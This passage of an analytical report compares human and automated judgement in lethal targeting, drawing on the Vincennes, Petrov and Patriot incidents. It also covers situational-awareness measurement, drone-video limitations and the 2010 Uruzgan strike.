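The report that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer called out that it was losing height, although his console would have shown it climbing. He may have confused the decreasing distance to the aircraft with its height. Navy medical staff suggested that he was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and, under stress, unconsciously made the evidence fit. Three others agreed that the aircraft was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached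 that view independently. One man remembered a height of 7,800 feet just before the missiles hit, but the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after impact.

Senior officers disagreed about how much this mistake mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been assumed hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the standing rule mattered more than the misread signal. Crist ordered the rule corrected.

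Rogers had plenty of context, and most of it suggested an attack. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots had thrown books and equipment across the control room. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both military and civilian aircraft. Intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the aircraft had not answered repeated warnings.

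Some of these signs were weaker than they seemed. The ship sent many of its warnings on a military channel that, according to the task force's own briefing, airliners would not answer. The warnings on the civilian distress channel did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and investigators thought the pilot was probably not listening to that channel during a busy climb.

The crew's recent experience could also mislead them about how likely an aircraft was to be military. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and 2 to airliners. On those figures, a challenged aircraft was almost certainly military, but ships challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. Judging by departures alone, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14, since six airline flights were due to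 leave that day and F-14s had been flying one patrol a day from there.

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of the possible threat for a little under four of those minutes. One officer told him the aircraft might be commercial, and he acknowledged the remark. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. By the time it was within about ten miles, he had less than a minute left.

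About 18 miles away, the crew of a less advanced ship, USS Sides, were watching the same aircraft. One sailor recalled judging it to be a regular pilgrim flight, and an officer recalled deciding it was not a threat. But the Sides was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Both men also gave their accounts after learning what had happened, and the false memory of 7,800 feet is a reason to trust recollections less than tapes.

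The tapes cannot prove that an airliner was the only reasonable interpretation. Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used civilian codes and flown along civilian routes. The ships' orders warned that a suicide attacker would probably appear normal until the last moment. A simple program that classified any climbing aircraft with a Mode III code as civilian would have saved Flight 655, but an enemy who learned of the rule could have used it to reach the ship.

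### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

The second incident took place on the night of 26 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more, and it rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as the flames of rocket engines. The Soviet government published no inquiry, so most of what is known comes from interviews Petrov gave years later, including one with the Washington Post in 1999.

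The reason Petrov gave most often was the number of missiles. He expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a massive strike, because five missiles would do little damage and leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the new satellite system, which he thought had gone into service too early. Ground radar showed no missiles. Petrov spoke of a gut feeling as well, and said he had been far from certain.

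The first two reasons were context that the satellite software lacked. It looked for bright flashes over American missile fields and had no information about how Americans might plan a war or about its own poor record. The radar evidence, by contrast, came from another machine. The absence of missiles on radar was weak evidence at first and became informative only as time passed, because a missile launched from the United States takes several minutes to rise above the horizon of a Soviet radar.

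Petrov also had context suggesting that the warning was real. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks before, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were extremely tense. Those facts could have made the warning more believable to another officer, much as the intelligence about the holiday weekend made an attack more believable to the crew of the Vincennes.

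Petrov's argument about numbers was a prediction about people, and it could have been wrong because an attacker might have fired a few missiles at Soviet leaders and command posts before the main strike. Still, a warning of only five missiles was much more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. Suppose that half of false alarms showed five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in 50 did. Seeing so few missiles would then divide the odds of a real attack by 25. Petrov thought of this rule during the alarm, but engineers could have put it into the software if they had thought of it earlier.

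Whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war is disputed. If he had called the warning real, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and Soviet leaders would have had to order a launch. When an American group honoured him in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations replied that no country would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of one system. Russia had an interest in making its controls look safe, and nobody can test how an ageing and fearful leadership would have reacted that night. The sounder claim is that Petrov, whose job was to check the warning, did not endorse a false one.

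### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system. Its software classifies each object largely by how it flies, and checks for a coded reply that identifies an aircraft as friendly. In March 2003 a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. In April another Patriot battery shot down a U.S. Navy jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third case, reported in Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response.

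In both shootdowns, the software classified a friendly aircraft as a missile. In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the Tornado was descending fast towards its base and roughly towards the battery, as a missile designed to destroy radars would. The criteria for such missiles were broad enough to include it. Its friendly-identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure, so it sent no reply.

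The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and they approved the launch. The board found that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. They had practised against generic threats instead of those they would meet in Iraq, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see the wider air picture. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's change of course would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

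The person in the loop had almost no evidence except the software's classification. The Iraqi air force was not flying, which could have raised doubts, since missiles that home in on radars usually come from aircraft. But the war was only days old, and a crew with a poor view of the airspace could not safely assume that Iraqi aircraft would stay on the ground.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the campaign. SpaceNews reported the panel's finding that commanders had given the system too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that from other sensors. It called these long-standing weaknesses "not exactly a surprise", a phrase quoted in Arms Control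 Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and wondered why nobody had mustered the support to fix them.

More operator involvement would not have been enough without better information. A soldier who sees only the word "missile" and has a minute to decide has little reason to overrule the software. Better links to other units might have saved the Tornado even if the software had stayed in control.

The panel nevertheless considered Patriot a substantial success. According to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. If the operators had reacted slowly enough to protect every friendly aircraft, some of those missiles might have got through.

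Base rates help explain Patriot's errors. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main campaign, more than 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would still raise about four false alarms, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. A crew that had trained in exercises with many enemy missiles would trust those warnings too much.

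### What selected incidents can prove

People who want human control of weapons like to cite Petrov, and the Patriot shootdowns also suit their argument. People who distrust human judgement prefer to cite the Vincennes. News reports about the Vincennes inquiry encouraged this use of the case before the inquiry's findings were published. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described overwrought sailors who misread the radar data and passed faulty information to their captain.

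People and machines both shaped the outcome in all three incidents. On the Vincennes, the radar data were right, but a device picked up a code from the wrong aircraft, a standing order led the crew to label the contact hostile, and people misread its height. In Kuwait, the software classified the aircraft wrongly, but people had set its criteria, trained the crew and sent the battery to war without all its radios. Petrov overruled one machine partly because another showed nothing.

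The incidents prove that certain failures are possible. A crew can believe that an aircraft is diving while their own screens show it climbing, and a person who must approve a launch may provide little protection. The incidents don't establish how often such failures happen, or whether people or machines cause more harm.

These incidents became famous because of how they ended. If the Vincennes had held fire, Flight 655 would have been one of more than a thousand civilian flights through the area that week. Suppose people make ten serious errors in every thousand decisions and software makes five. Critics of the software could still describe its five errors in detail, and readers could not tell from those accounts that the software had the better record.

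Arguments based on the Vincennes incident also tend to omit the USS Stark. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired missiles at the Stark, killing 37 of its crew, and the ship never fired back. Fogarty listed the memory of that attack among the influences on Rogers. A fair account of judgement in the Gulf has to include both the error of waiting too long and the opposite error of firing too soon.

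Petrov's reasons suggest that he judged well, but his success alone does not show it. No nuclear attack on the Soviet Union ever came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right every time.

### What a fair count would need

No published study has counted the correct decisions alongside the mistakes. The Patriot system seems dangerous if its mistakes are counted per target, but safe if they are counted per sortie in the same campaign. If it fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, 82 per cent of its targets were real threats. It shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

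A fair count would begin with a list of cases chosen before anyone knew how they ended, such as every aircraft that approached a ship to within 50 miles. Somebody would have to establish what each aircraft was, including those the crew ignored. The American task force's tally of 150 challenges was a useful start, but it left out every aircraft that no ship challenged.

The count would also need separate judgements from the people and the software, recorded before either could influence the other. Otherwise the two would be hard to tell apart, as they were on the Vincennes once the display showed the crew's guess as the aircraft's label. The count should list wrongful strikes and missed threats separately, and should also separate out cases with heavy workloads, little time or a deceptive enemy.

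Real operations could not supply enough cases. Suppose one arrangement shot down a friendly aircraft once in 20,000 sorties and another did so once in 40,000. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 940,000 sorties under each arrangement, or about 23 times the number flown in the 2003 Iraq campaign, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Exercises and replays of recorded tracks could provide many more cases. In 1988, Fogarty suggested that live missile exercises include drones flying like airliners, with the proper transponder codes, near simulated hostile targets, and that aircraft playing the enemy pose as airliners. Navies could give the same tracks to crews and to software and compare how often each fired on an airliner or let an attacker through.

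The crews would have to work under something like the pressure on the Vincennes, with a second battle to manage, equipment failing and only minutes to decide. A calm exercise would leave out much of what went wrong that day. Even a stressful one could not fully reproduce the fear of dying, which affects people but not software, so the crews would probably perform somewhat better in an exercise than in battle.

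## How remote sensors and screens change what an operator knows

The men in the control room of the Vincennes saw the airliner they shot down only as a symbol on a display, with a label and some numbers. The crew of an armed drone sees video that may have travelled thousands of kilometres. Any sensor, data link or display between an operator and the scene is a mediated interface. It leaves things out and may add others, such as the mistaken label "F-14". A person at a screen may therefore have little more information than the software does.

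### Three levels of awareness

The American engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, proposed the best-known definition of situational awareness in the 1980s. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) explains that she divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next.

Suppose a drone crew is watching a car. At the first level, they notice that it has stopped beside a wall. At the second, they understand that the driver is waiting for a passenger. At the third, they expect the car to leave for the market within a minute. A crew that cannot see the passenger will probably get the second and third levels wrong. A crew can also see everything and still misunderstand it, in which case a sharper camera will not help.

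Endsley also developed a widely used test of awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation, hide the displays, ask the operator what was happening and compare the answers with the simulation's record. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers stopped a flight simulation six times and asked 38 questions in all, and the participants turned away from the displays to answer. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) applies the method to people working with a robot. In one test, a remote-controlled car suddenly crosses the participant's path. The headset goes white, the robot stops, and the participant answers three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings.

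The method also works for headquarters staff. In *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a quiz appeared on each officer's screen twice a day during a command exercise. The method is hard to use in real operations because researchers must know in advance what will happen to write suitable questions. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes an alternative in which researchers ask questions while the task continues, although answering may distract the operator.

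A simpler method asks operators to rate themselves. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique has ten questions, which cover the operator's understanding (U), the demands on attention (D) and the attention available to meet them (A). The score is:

U − (D − A)

Self-ratings are easy to collect, but they measure how aware people feel. The petty officer on the Vincennes who called out that the airliner was descending, when it was climbing, might have rated his understanding highly.

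*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found 38 ways to measure awareness and little evidence that most of them work. One of them, SAGAT, had the most support but was awkward to use. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate association between awareness and task performance, so even a good awareness score is only a partial guide to how well someone will do the job.

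*Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that some researchers also question the model, arguing that people move back and forth between what they expect and what they see rather than building awareness one level after another. It also warns that test questions may reflect the researchers' own idea of what an operator ought to know. An operator who cannot recall a car's colour may have been right to ignore it. A score that counts only correct answers does not show whether the operator knew which answers were guesses.

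### What fits in the picture

Between the scene and the crew, the camera is usually where most of the context disappears. A camera's field of view is the angle it takes in. If it looks squarely at a scene, the width it covers is:

width = 2 × distance × tan(field of view / 2)

At 6 km, a camera with a 2-degree field of view covers an area about 210 m across. Zooming in to 0.5 degrees narrows this to about 52 m. A person standing in the street has a field of view of roughly 200 degrees, though only the centre is sharp.

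Zooming in cuts the visible area to one sixteenth but shows four times as much detail in each direction. If the picture is 1,280 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 16 cm in the wide view and 4 cm in the narrow one. A rifle 90 cm long and 5 cm thick is five or six pixels long and less than one pixel thick in the wide view. In the narrow view, it is about 22 pixels long and one pixel thick. The crew could see that a man was carrying something long and thin, but they might not be able to tell a rifle from a shovel.

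The narrow view can also hide a bystander. Suppose the target is in the centre of the 52 m picture and a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. The edge of the picture is 26 m from the target, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 30 m in that time, so a child who is out of sight when the crew fire could be next to the target when the missile hits.

Drone operators compare this narrow view to looking through a soda straw. Terwilliger (2012), in *Effects of Visual Interaction Methods on Simulated Unmanned Aircraft Operator Situational Awareness*, tested how much a movable camera helps. He divided 150 volunteers into five equal groups. One had a fixed camera, and the others could turn theirs with a joystick, a head tracker or one of two kinds of thumb switch. The scene, three camera views wide and three high, contained coloured shapes. Terwilliger froze it five times and asked three questions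 each time, such as how many blue objects there were.

The fixed-camera group scored 54.6 per cent on average, and the other groups scored between 92 and 95 per cent. The gap is about five to six standard deviations, which is extremely large for an experiment on people. But the fixed-camera group could see only one ninth of the scene, so they could not count the blue objects in the rest. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of how much awareness a real drone crew loses.

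The volunteers also had no aircraft to fly, and the shapes stayed still until the next set appeared. On a real mission, a crew that turns the camera to look around may lose the person it is following. Terwilliger acknowledges that a pilot might need both hands for the flight controls. One answer is to add another camera. Endsley told a workshop that research had shown benefits from multiple cameras and wider views, according to the National Academies' *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (2018).

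### Compression and delay

The picture then has to fit through a radio or satellite link. Colour video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames a second is about 660 million bits a second. If the link carries 3 million bits a second, compression has to shrink the video to less than half of one per cent of its size. It does this mainly by sending only the changes between frames and simplifying fine detail. Roads and buildings usually survive, but a thin object that barely stands out from its background may not. Compression can also create blocks and smears that look like objects. If the link falters and the picture freezes, the crew may briefly think the people in it have stopped moving.

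The link also adds delay. With a two-second delay, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 30 m from where the screen shows it. The edge of the 52 m picture is only 26 m from the centre, so if the camera is still and the car is driving across the view, a car shown at the centre has already left the camera's view. The operator's command to turn the camera then takes time to reach it.

A crew who know the length of the delay can allow for it when a car is on a straight road, but not reliably if the driver may brake or turn, because they would then have to predict what the driver will do.

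Even short delays make steering harder. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick. The software delayed their commands by 0 to 500 milliseconds. The drivers were slower and less accurate with longer delays, and both effects became statistically clear between 200 and 300 milliseconds. With differences between the drivers set aside, delay accounted for 67 per cent of the remaining variation in speed and 81 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, so the drivers may have been working harder before their driving visibly suffered.

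Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay, partly because they found no significant difference between 400 and 500. This is a weak basis for a safety limit, because an experiment with only ten drivers could easily miss a real difference. The estimated drop in speed between 400 and 500 milliseconds was about 60 per cent as large as the drop between 200 and 300. Driving had also become worse at delays well below 400 milliseconds.

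The experiment measured the drivers' steering and did not test whether they understood what they saw. A drone that follows waypoints on autopilot does not need constant steering, so its crew can tolerate a much longer delay in flying it, but a delayed view of a moving target is still a problem.

### Missing sound and movement

Pilots on board an aircraft hear the engine and feel turbulence, but remote pilots usually don't. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2019) links the loss of such cues to higher accident rates than in manned aircraft. Drury, Richer and colleagues, in *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, cite a finding that more than half of drone mishaps came from problems in how people and systems worked together. That category also includes badly designed controls and poor training, and drones can differ from manned aircraft in reliability,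 so the missing cues probably explain only part of the difference in accident rates. Crash rates are also poor evidence of how well crews identify people on the ground.

*Remotely Piloted Aircraft* tested how sound and display type affected 18 pilots flying a drone. They watched the drone directly or viewed its camera feed on a monitor or through goggles, with and without live sound. Sound improved their flying on some tasks and made it worse on others. Pilots using the monitor kept closer to their course and schedule than those watching the drone directly. A screen is not always worse than the naked eye, since the camera points where the aircraft is going, while someone on the ground has to judge its position from a distance.

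Engineers have also tried to restore the feeling of movement. *Visual-Vestibular Feedback for Enhanced Situational Awareness in Teleoperation of UAVs* (2010) describes a test in which 12 people flew a small drone remotely from a moving platform that reproduced the drone's motion. A later experiment on hovering, *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014), varied the strength of the motion and found the benefit its title states. *Full-Body Haptic Cueing for Augmented Operator Perception* (2026) describes vibrations on the body meant to help a pilot steer a swarm between obstacles in good and poor visibility. According to Task & Purpose, U.S. Army researchers have worked on sound and touch cues for drone crews whose eyes are already busy.

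Such cues can convey only what engineers have designed them to convey. A vibration can warn the operator that the drone has detected a wall, but it will not reproduce the odd rattle that makes a pilot on board check the engine. Hovering and avoiding obstacles are also very different tasks from deciding whether a man is armed.

### Maps, labels and highlighted objects

Designers can restore some lost context by surrounding the video with a map. Drury and colleagues asked 12 people to search simulated drone footage for lost hunters and mark each hunter's position on a paper map. Each person did the task twice, once with plain video and once with the video set inside a computer-generated landscape that showed an outline of the drone. The hunters were in different places the second time, so nobody could rely on memory.

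Their marks were off by an average of 66 mm with plain video and 54 mm with the landscape. If the map was at 1:24,000, a common scale for American topographic maps, those errors were about 1.6 km and 1.3 km on the ground. The improvement was moderate, at about 0.65 standard deviations, and four of the 12 people did worse with the landscape.

The result also depends heavily on one participant, who marked no hunters with plain video. Drury and colleagues counted each unmarked hunter as a 125 mm error, roughly what a blind guess would give. Without that participant, the improvement falls to about 10 mm and is no longer statistically significant. Participants missed about three hunters each with either display, so there is little sign that the landscape helped them notice hunters, though it may have helped them work out where a hunter was.

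Air Force researchers found a clearer benefit on a related task. In *"Picture-in-Picture" Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display*, people searched for landmarks better when artificial terrain surrounded the video. They also studied the effects of added symbols that do not line up with the picture. At 6 km, an error of 0.1 degrees in the camera's recorded direction shifts a label by about 10 m, which could move it from one house to the next.

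A correctly placed label can still hide uncertainty. Suppose software puts a red "hostile" symbol on any aircraft whose probability of being hostile is above 0.5. Under the peacetime threshold of 0.9, the captain should hold fire on an aircraft at 0.6 and may fire on one at 0.95, but the two look identical on the display. Whoever chose the 0.5 cutoff has made part of the captain's judgement in advance, perhaps without knowing it. The designer could instead show the probability, the evidence behind it and how old that evidence is, but the crew might not have time to read that much text for every aircraft.

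Highlighting also changes where people look. Suppose an operator searching alone finds 70 of 100 vehicles hidden in a wood. Software then draws boxes around objects it classifies as vehicles, and the operator finds 95 per cent of the boxed vehicles but only 40 per cent of the others. If the software boxes 80 of the vehicles, the operator finds 84. If the enemy improves its camouflage and the software boxes only 40, the operator finds 62 and would have done better without it. Highlighting helps in this example only if the software boxes at least 55 of the 100 vehicles.

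Even when the total rises to 84, the operator misses 60 per cent of the vehicles that the software has not boxed, up from 30. These are the hardest vehicles for the software to detect, and they may include the most valuable ones if an enemy has hidden those well. Evaluators could check for this problem by planting vehicles that they know the software will miss and counting how many the operators find.

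### One picture from many sensors

Militaries increasingly want displays that combine radar, video, intercepted signals and reports from soldiers. A combined picture can fill gaps that no single sensor can, and it saves the operator from comparing separate screens. But it can also make weak evidence look strong, because a single symbol on a map doesn't show whether the reports behind it came from the same source. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a vehicle is a missile launcher, and each of two reports would multiply the odds by four on its own, the probability rises to 80 per cent if the reports are independent. It rises only to 50 per cent if both came from the same radar image, because the second report then adds no new evidence.

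The information behind the symbols may also differ in age. A radar position may be one second old, while a soldier's report of a car may be ten minutes old. At 15 m/s, that car could now be 9 km from its reported position. A display that fades or enlarges a symbol as its information ages would show the crew which positions may be out of date.

Combining accurate reports can also produce a false description if the reports concern different objects, as when the Vincennes crew attached a stray military code to the airliner.

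### Words, handovers and several drones

A drone crew seldom decides alone. The person controlling the camera describes the scene to others by voice or in a chat window, and some of those people may have no video. If the camera operator reports "maybe a rifle", and each person who passes this on keeps the "maybe" four times out of five, the report will still include it only about half the time after three people have passed it on. Newcomers can read the earlier chat messages, but a correction spoken over the radio may never reach the people reading the chat. Crews' descriptions of what they saw were also important in the mistaken strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021.

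Much of what robot operators say concerns the robot itself. Drury and colleagues cite an experiment with ground robots in which 51 per cent of operators' communications were about the robot's condition, location or surroundings. In another experiment, rescue workers spent about 30 per cent of their time trying to find out where their robot was and what was around it. An interface that makes those facts obvious would leave operators more time for their other tasks.

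Information can also be lost when one crew hands over to another. An outgoing crew may have watched a house for six hours and seen children arrive at noon. If they tell the next crew only that two men are inside, the new crew starts without knowing about the children, even though the camera has not moved. Commanders could test their handover procedure by asking both crews the same questions immediately after a handover in an exercise.

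An operator who controls several drones goes through smaller handovers all day, because they have to rebuild their awareness of each drone in turn. Suppose a drone can fly alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. One operator could in theory manage six, since six turns of 20 seconds fill the 120-second cycle. If the operator needs another 10 seconds to work out what each drone is doing, the limit falls to four. If two drones need help at once, one has to wait.

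A limit on the number of aircraft per operator that is based on safe flying may still be too high for watching people. An operator who looks at five video feeds in rotation, for 20 seconds each, has a one-in-four chance of seeing any part of a five-second event on one of them. Software could direct the operator to the right feed, but only for events it recognises.

*FleetScape* (2026) addresses the supervision problem with a miniature three-dimensional landscape on which one person can follow and direct a fleet of drones. Its designers paused the task to ask experienced drone pilots questions, including which buildings had drones working on them and how many drones had stopped because of faults such as lost GPS. These are sensible questions for a fleet manager, but someone could answer both correctly without knowing what any of the cameras had filmed.

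### Video goggles in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has made it extremely common for operators to view the battlefield through a drone's camera. A first-person-view drone sends live video to its pilot's goggles, and the attack version carries an explosive to the target. The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month on average in 2025, up from about 10,000 a month in 2024.

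Goggles fill the pilot's vision with the drone's forward view, which suits precise flying but blocks out everything else, including the pilot's own surroundings. Teams have responded by dividing the work. RSI Europe, a drone company, writes that the pilot does not have to maintain situational awareness because other team members do. By contrast, Terwilliger reported in 2012 that the U.S. Army was looking into replacing a two-person drone crew with a single soldier.

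Because the work is divided, the pilot who steers the drone into the target may know the least about the area around it. The pilot's teammates have to pass on anything that should stop the attack, and they have little time, since a drone flying at 25 m/s covers the last 200 m in eight seconds. Drivers in Chen's study became clearly worse when the video delay was 200 to 300 milliseconds. At 25 m/s, that delay puts the drone 5 to 7.5 m ahead of what the pilot sees.

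In Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), nine experienced Ukrainian pilots interviewed at a competition put tactics, practice and teamwork ahead of reflexes. They had all done well enough to be there, so their account may not describe ordinary crews. Jajcay, who served for six months on an attack-drone team in the Donbas, writes in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that he arrived excited about the technology and left somewhat disillusioned. Videos of successful strikes are even more selective than either account, because they leave out failed flights.

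*In the era of precise mass, FPVs are outgrowing the pilot* (Macaulay, 2026) argues that the future of first-person-view (FPV) drones is autonomous. Software on the drone could complete an attack after jamming cut the video, but the pilot would not be able to see or react to a civilian who stepped into the camera's view in the last few seconds.

### The advantages of distance

Distance can also help judgement. A remote crew may face no personal danger, and it can watch a place for hours, replay the video and ask a lawyer or an analyst for help. The captain of the Vincennes had none of these advantages. The experiments on cameras, delay and sound did not test these advantages, so support for them comes mostly from reasoning and from what crews report.

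Under the threshold rule, a crew who may die if they hold fire have to count their own lives in the harm a missed threat could cause. If waiting endangers only a drone, that harm is smaller and the crew can demand stronger evidence before firing. But drones often protect soldiers on the ground, and a missed threat may then cause as much harm as if the crew were in danger themselves. The drone crew in Uruzgan were in this situation.

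Some remote operators are also in danger. First-person-view teams in Ukraine work within reach of enemy weapons, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian spies detonate explosive-rigged FPV goggles across Russia, targeting drone operators* (2025) reports that dozens of sets of goggles used by Russian pilots exploded in early February 2025. The nine pilots who spoke to Kyiv Post said they slept well and regarded their strikes as necessary defence. Their accounts are some evidence of how successful pilots feel, but do not show that pilots identify targets more accurately than soldiers who are closer to them.

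Longer observation helps if it brings new kinds of evidence. A crew watching a house for a day, rather than ten minutes, can learn who lives there. More hours of the same ambiguous video may make them more confident without making them more accurate, and people's attention tends to fade over long periods. The crew in Kabul followed a car for hours and still mistook an aid worker for a terrorist.

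A remote crew can replay video to settle whether a man picked something up, whereas a pilot flying past gets no second look. But a car at 15 m/s travels 900 m while the crew spend a minute reviewing video, so somebody else has to keep watching the live picture. Replay also cannot recover detail that the camera missed or that compression removed before the video was recorded.

Consultation works best when the people consulted have different information. If three analysts are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all three are watching the same blurred video, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the vote may be hardly more accurate than one analyst's judgement. A soldier who can see the other side of the house would probably help more than a fourth analyst at the screen.

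## Two mistaken strikes guided by drone video

Remote crews can watch for hours and consult other people. They had both advantages before two American strikes that killed civilians in Afghanistan. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew followed a group of vehicles for about four hours before helicopters destroyed them. In Kabul in 2021, a team tracked one car for eight hours and then hit it with a missile. In both cases, the video showed children before anyone fired.

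### Uruzgan, February 2010

At about 3 a.m. on 21 February, an American special forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* describes how they found the village deserted and intercepted radio calls for an attack on them. Vehicles were also driving towards the village. The team's air controller, who directed aircraft from the ground, called in a Predator drone to watch the vehicles.

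The drone's crew was in Nevada. Analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages. The pilot relayed reports by radio to the controller, who kept the ground commander, an Army captain, informed. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official record of the crew's conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* sets those conversations beside interviews from the Army's investigation, so readers can follow individual reports from one person to the next.

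At 5:34 a gunship that had been protecting the team left because it was low on fuel. At about the same time, the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the screeners reported a "possible weapon". Two minutes later the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and at 5:38 they reported two. The camera operator did not believe them, and the pilot asked why they had not said "possible child". He then told the controller that the screeners were reporting a possible rifle and "two possible children", although they had not used the word "possible" about the children. The pilot later told investigators that the crew added the word when they were unsure of a screener's report.

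At 5:40 the screeners reported that a man had helped a child into the back of a vehicle. The crew thought they saw a scuffle. A minute later, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the screeners. It is unclear whether both reports described the same event.

Reports of weapons became stronger as reports of children became weaker. At 5:36 staff at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar logged that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people carrying weapons, although the drone's crew identified only three rifles in the whole operation. The captain then asked for helicopters in case of an attack, but the helicopter base received the request as a call from troops already in a fight. Soon after take-off at 6:30, a helicopter officer said on the radio that 35 to 50 Taliban with heavy weapons were manoeuvring against the team.

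The passengers stopped to pray at 6:17, which the camera operator took as a sign that they were Taliban. The vehicles were then six or seven kilometres from the nearest troops, and the captain planned to let them come closer before attacking. Instead they drove west, and were 21 kilometres from Khod when the helicopters fired at 8:46.

According to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, the helicopter crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women were present. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban have persecuted, and they had travelled together in the dark for safety. Nobody found any weapons. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 dead and 12 injured, while Holder gives the military's figure as up to 16 dead.

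### What went wrong at Uruzgan

The image was poor evidence about weapons and ages. The crew were using an infrared camera with a narrow view, and the unit in Florida, which doubled the number of people watching, saw the same picture. The screeners were right about the children, but they also agreed with the crew about rifles that did not exist, so their reputation as careful observers ignored by a reckless crew is only half true. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reports that the captain ordered the strike partly on the basis of analysis by the contractor who oversaw the screeners.

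Confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for what one already believes, did more damage. When the camera operator noticed cold spots on the men's chests, the pilot replied that Afghans had been wrapping things in their clothes to keep crews from identifying what they carried. On that reasoning, the lack of a visible weapon counted as evidence of an attack, just as a visible weapon would have.

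Both cannot be true. Suppose the crew think there is a 50 per cent chance that the men are fighters. They also think there is a 40 per cent chance that the next close look will show a weapon, which would raise their estimate to 80 per cent. If x is their estimate after a look that shows no weapon, the two possible results must average out to the estimate they started with:

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × x = 0.5

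This makes x 0.3, so seeing no weapon should lower their estimate from 50 to 30 per cent. If fighters usually hide their weapons, the estimate falls by less, but it cannot rise.

The pilot also accepted a possible rifle more readily than a possible child. The consequences of a mistake did not justify this, since a false report of a child would only have made the crew look again, while missing a child could lead to the child's death.

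Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, listed four causes of the strike: the crew's actions, the captain's decision, ineffective command posts and "ill-defined terminology". Terms such as "military-age male" made an unarmed passenger sound like a fighter. After the screeners, the crew and the controller discussed the children, they were relabelled "adolescents", which restricted an attack much less. The controller said that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

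The headquarters in Kandahar had the drone video on a giant screen, but the officer running the night shift had been in the job for three weeks. He acknowledged each report but did not wake his superiors. Nobody on the shift called either of the military legal offices that could have advised the captain.

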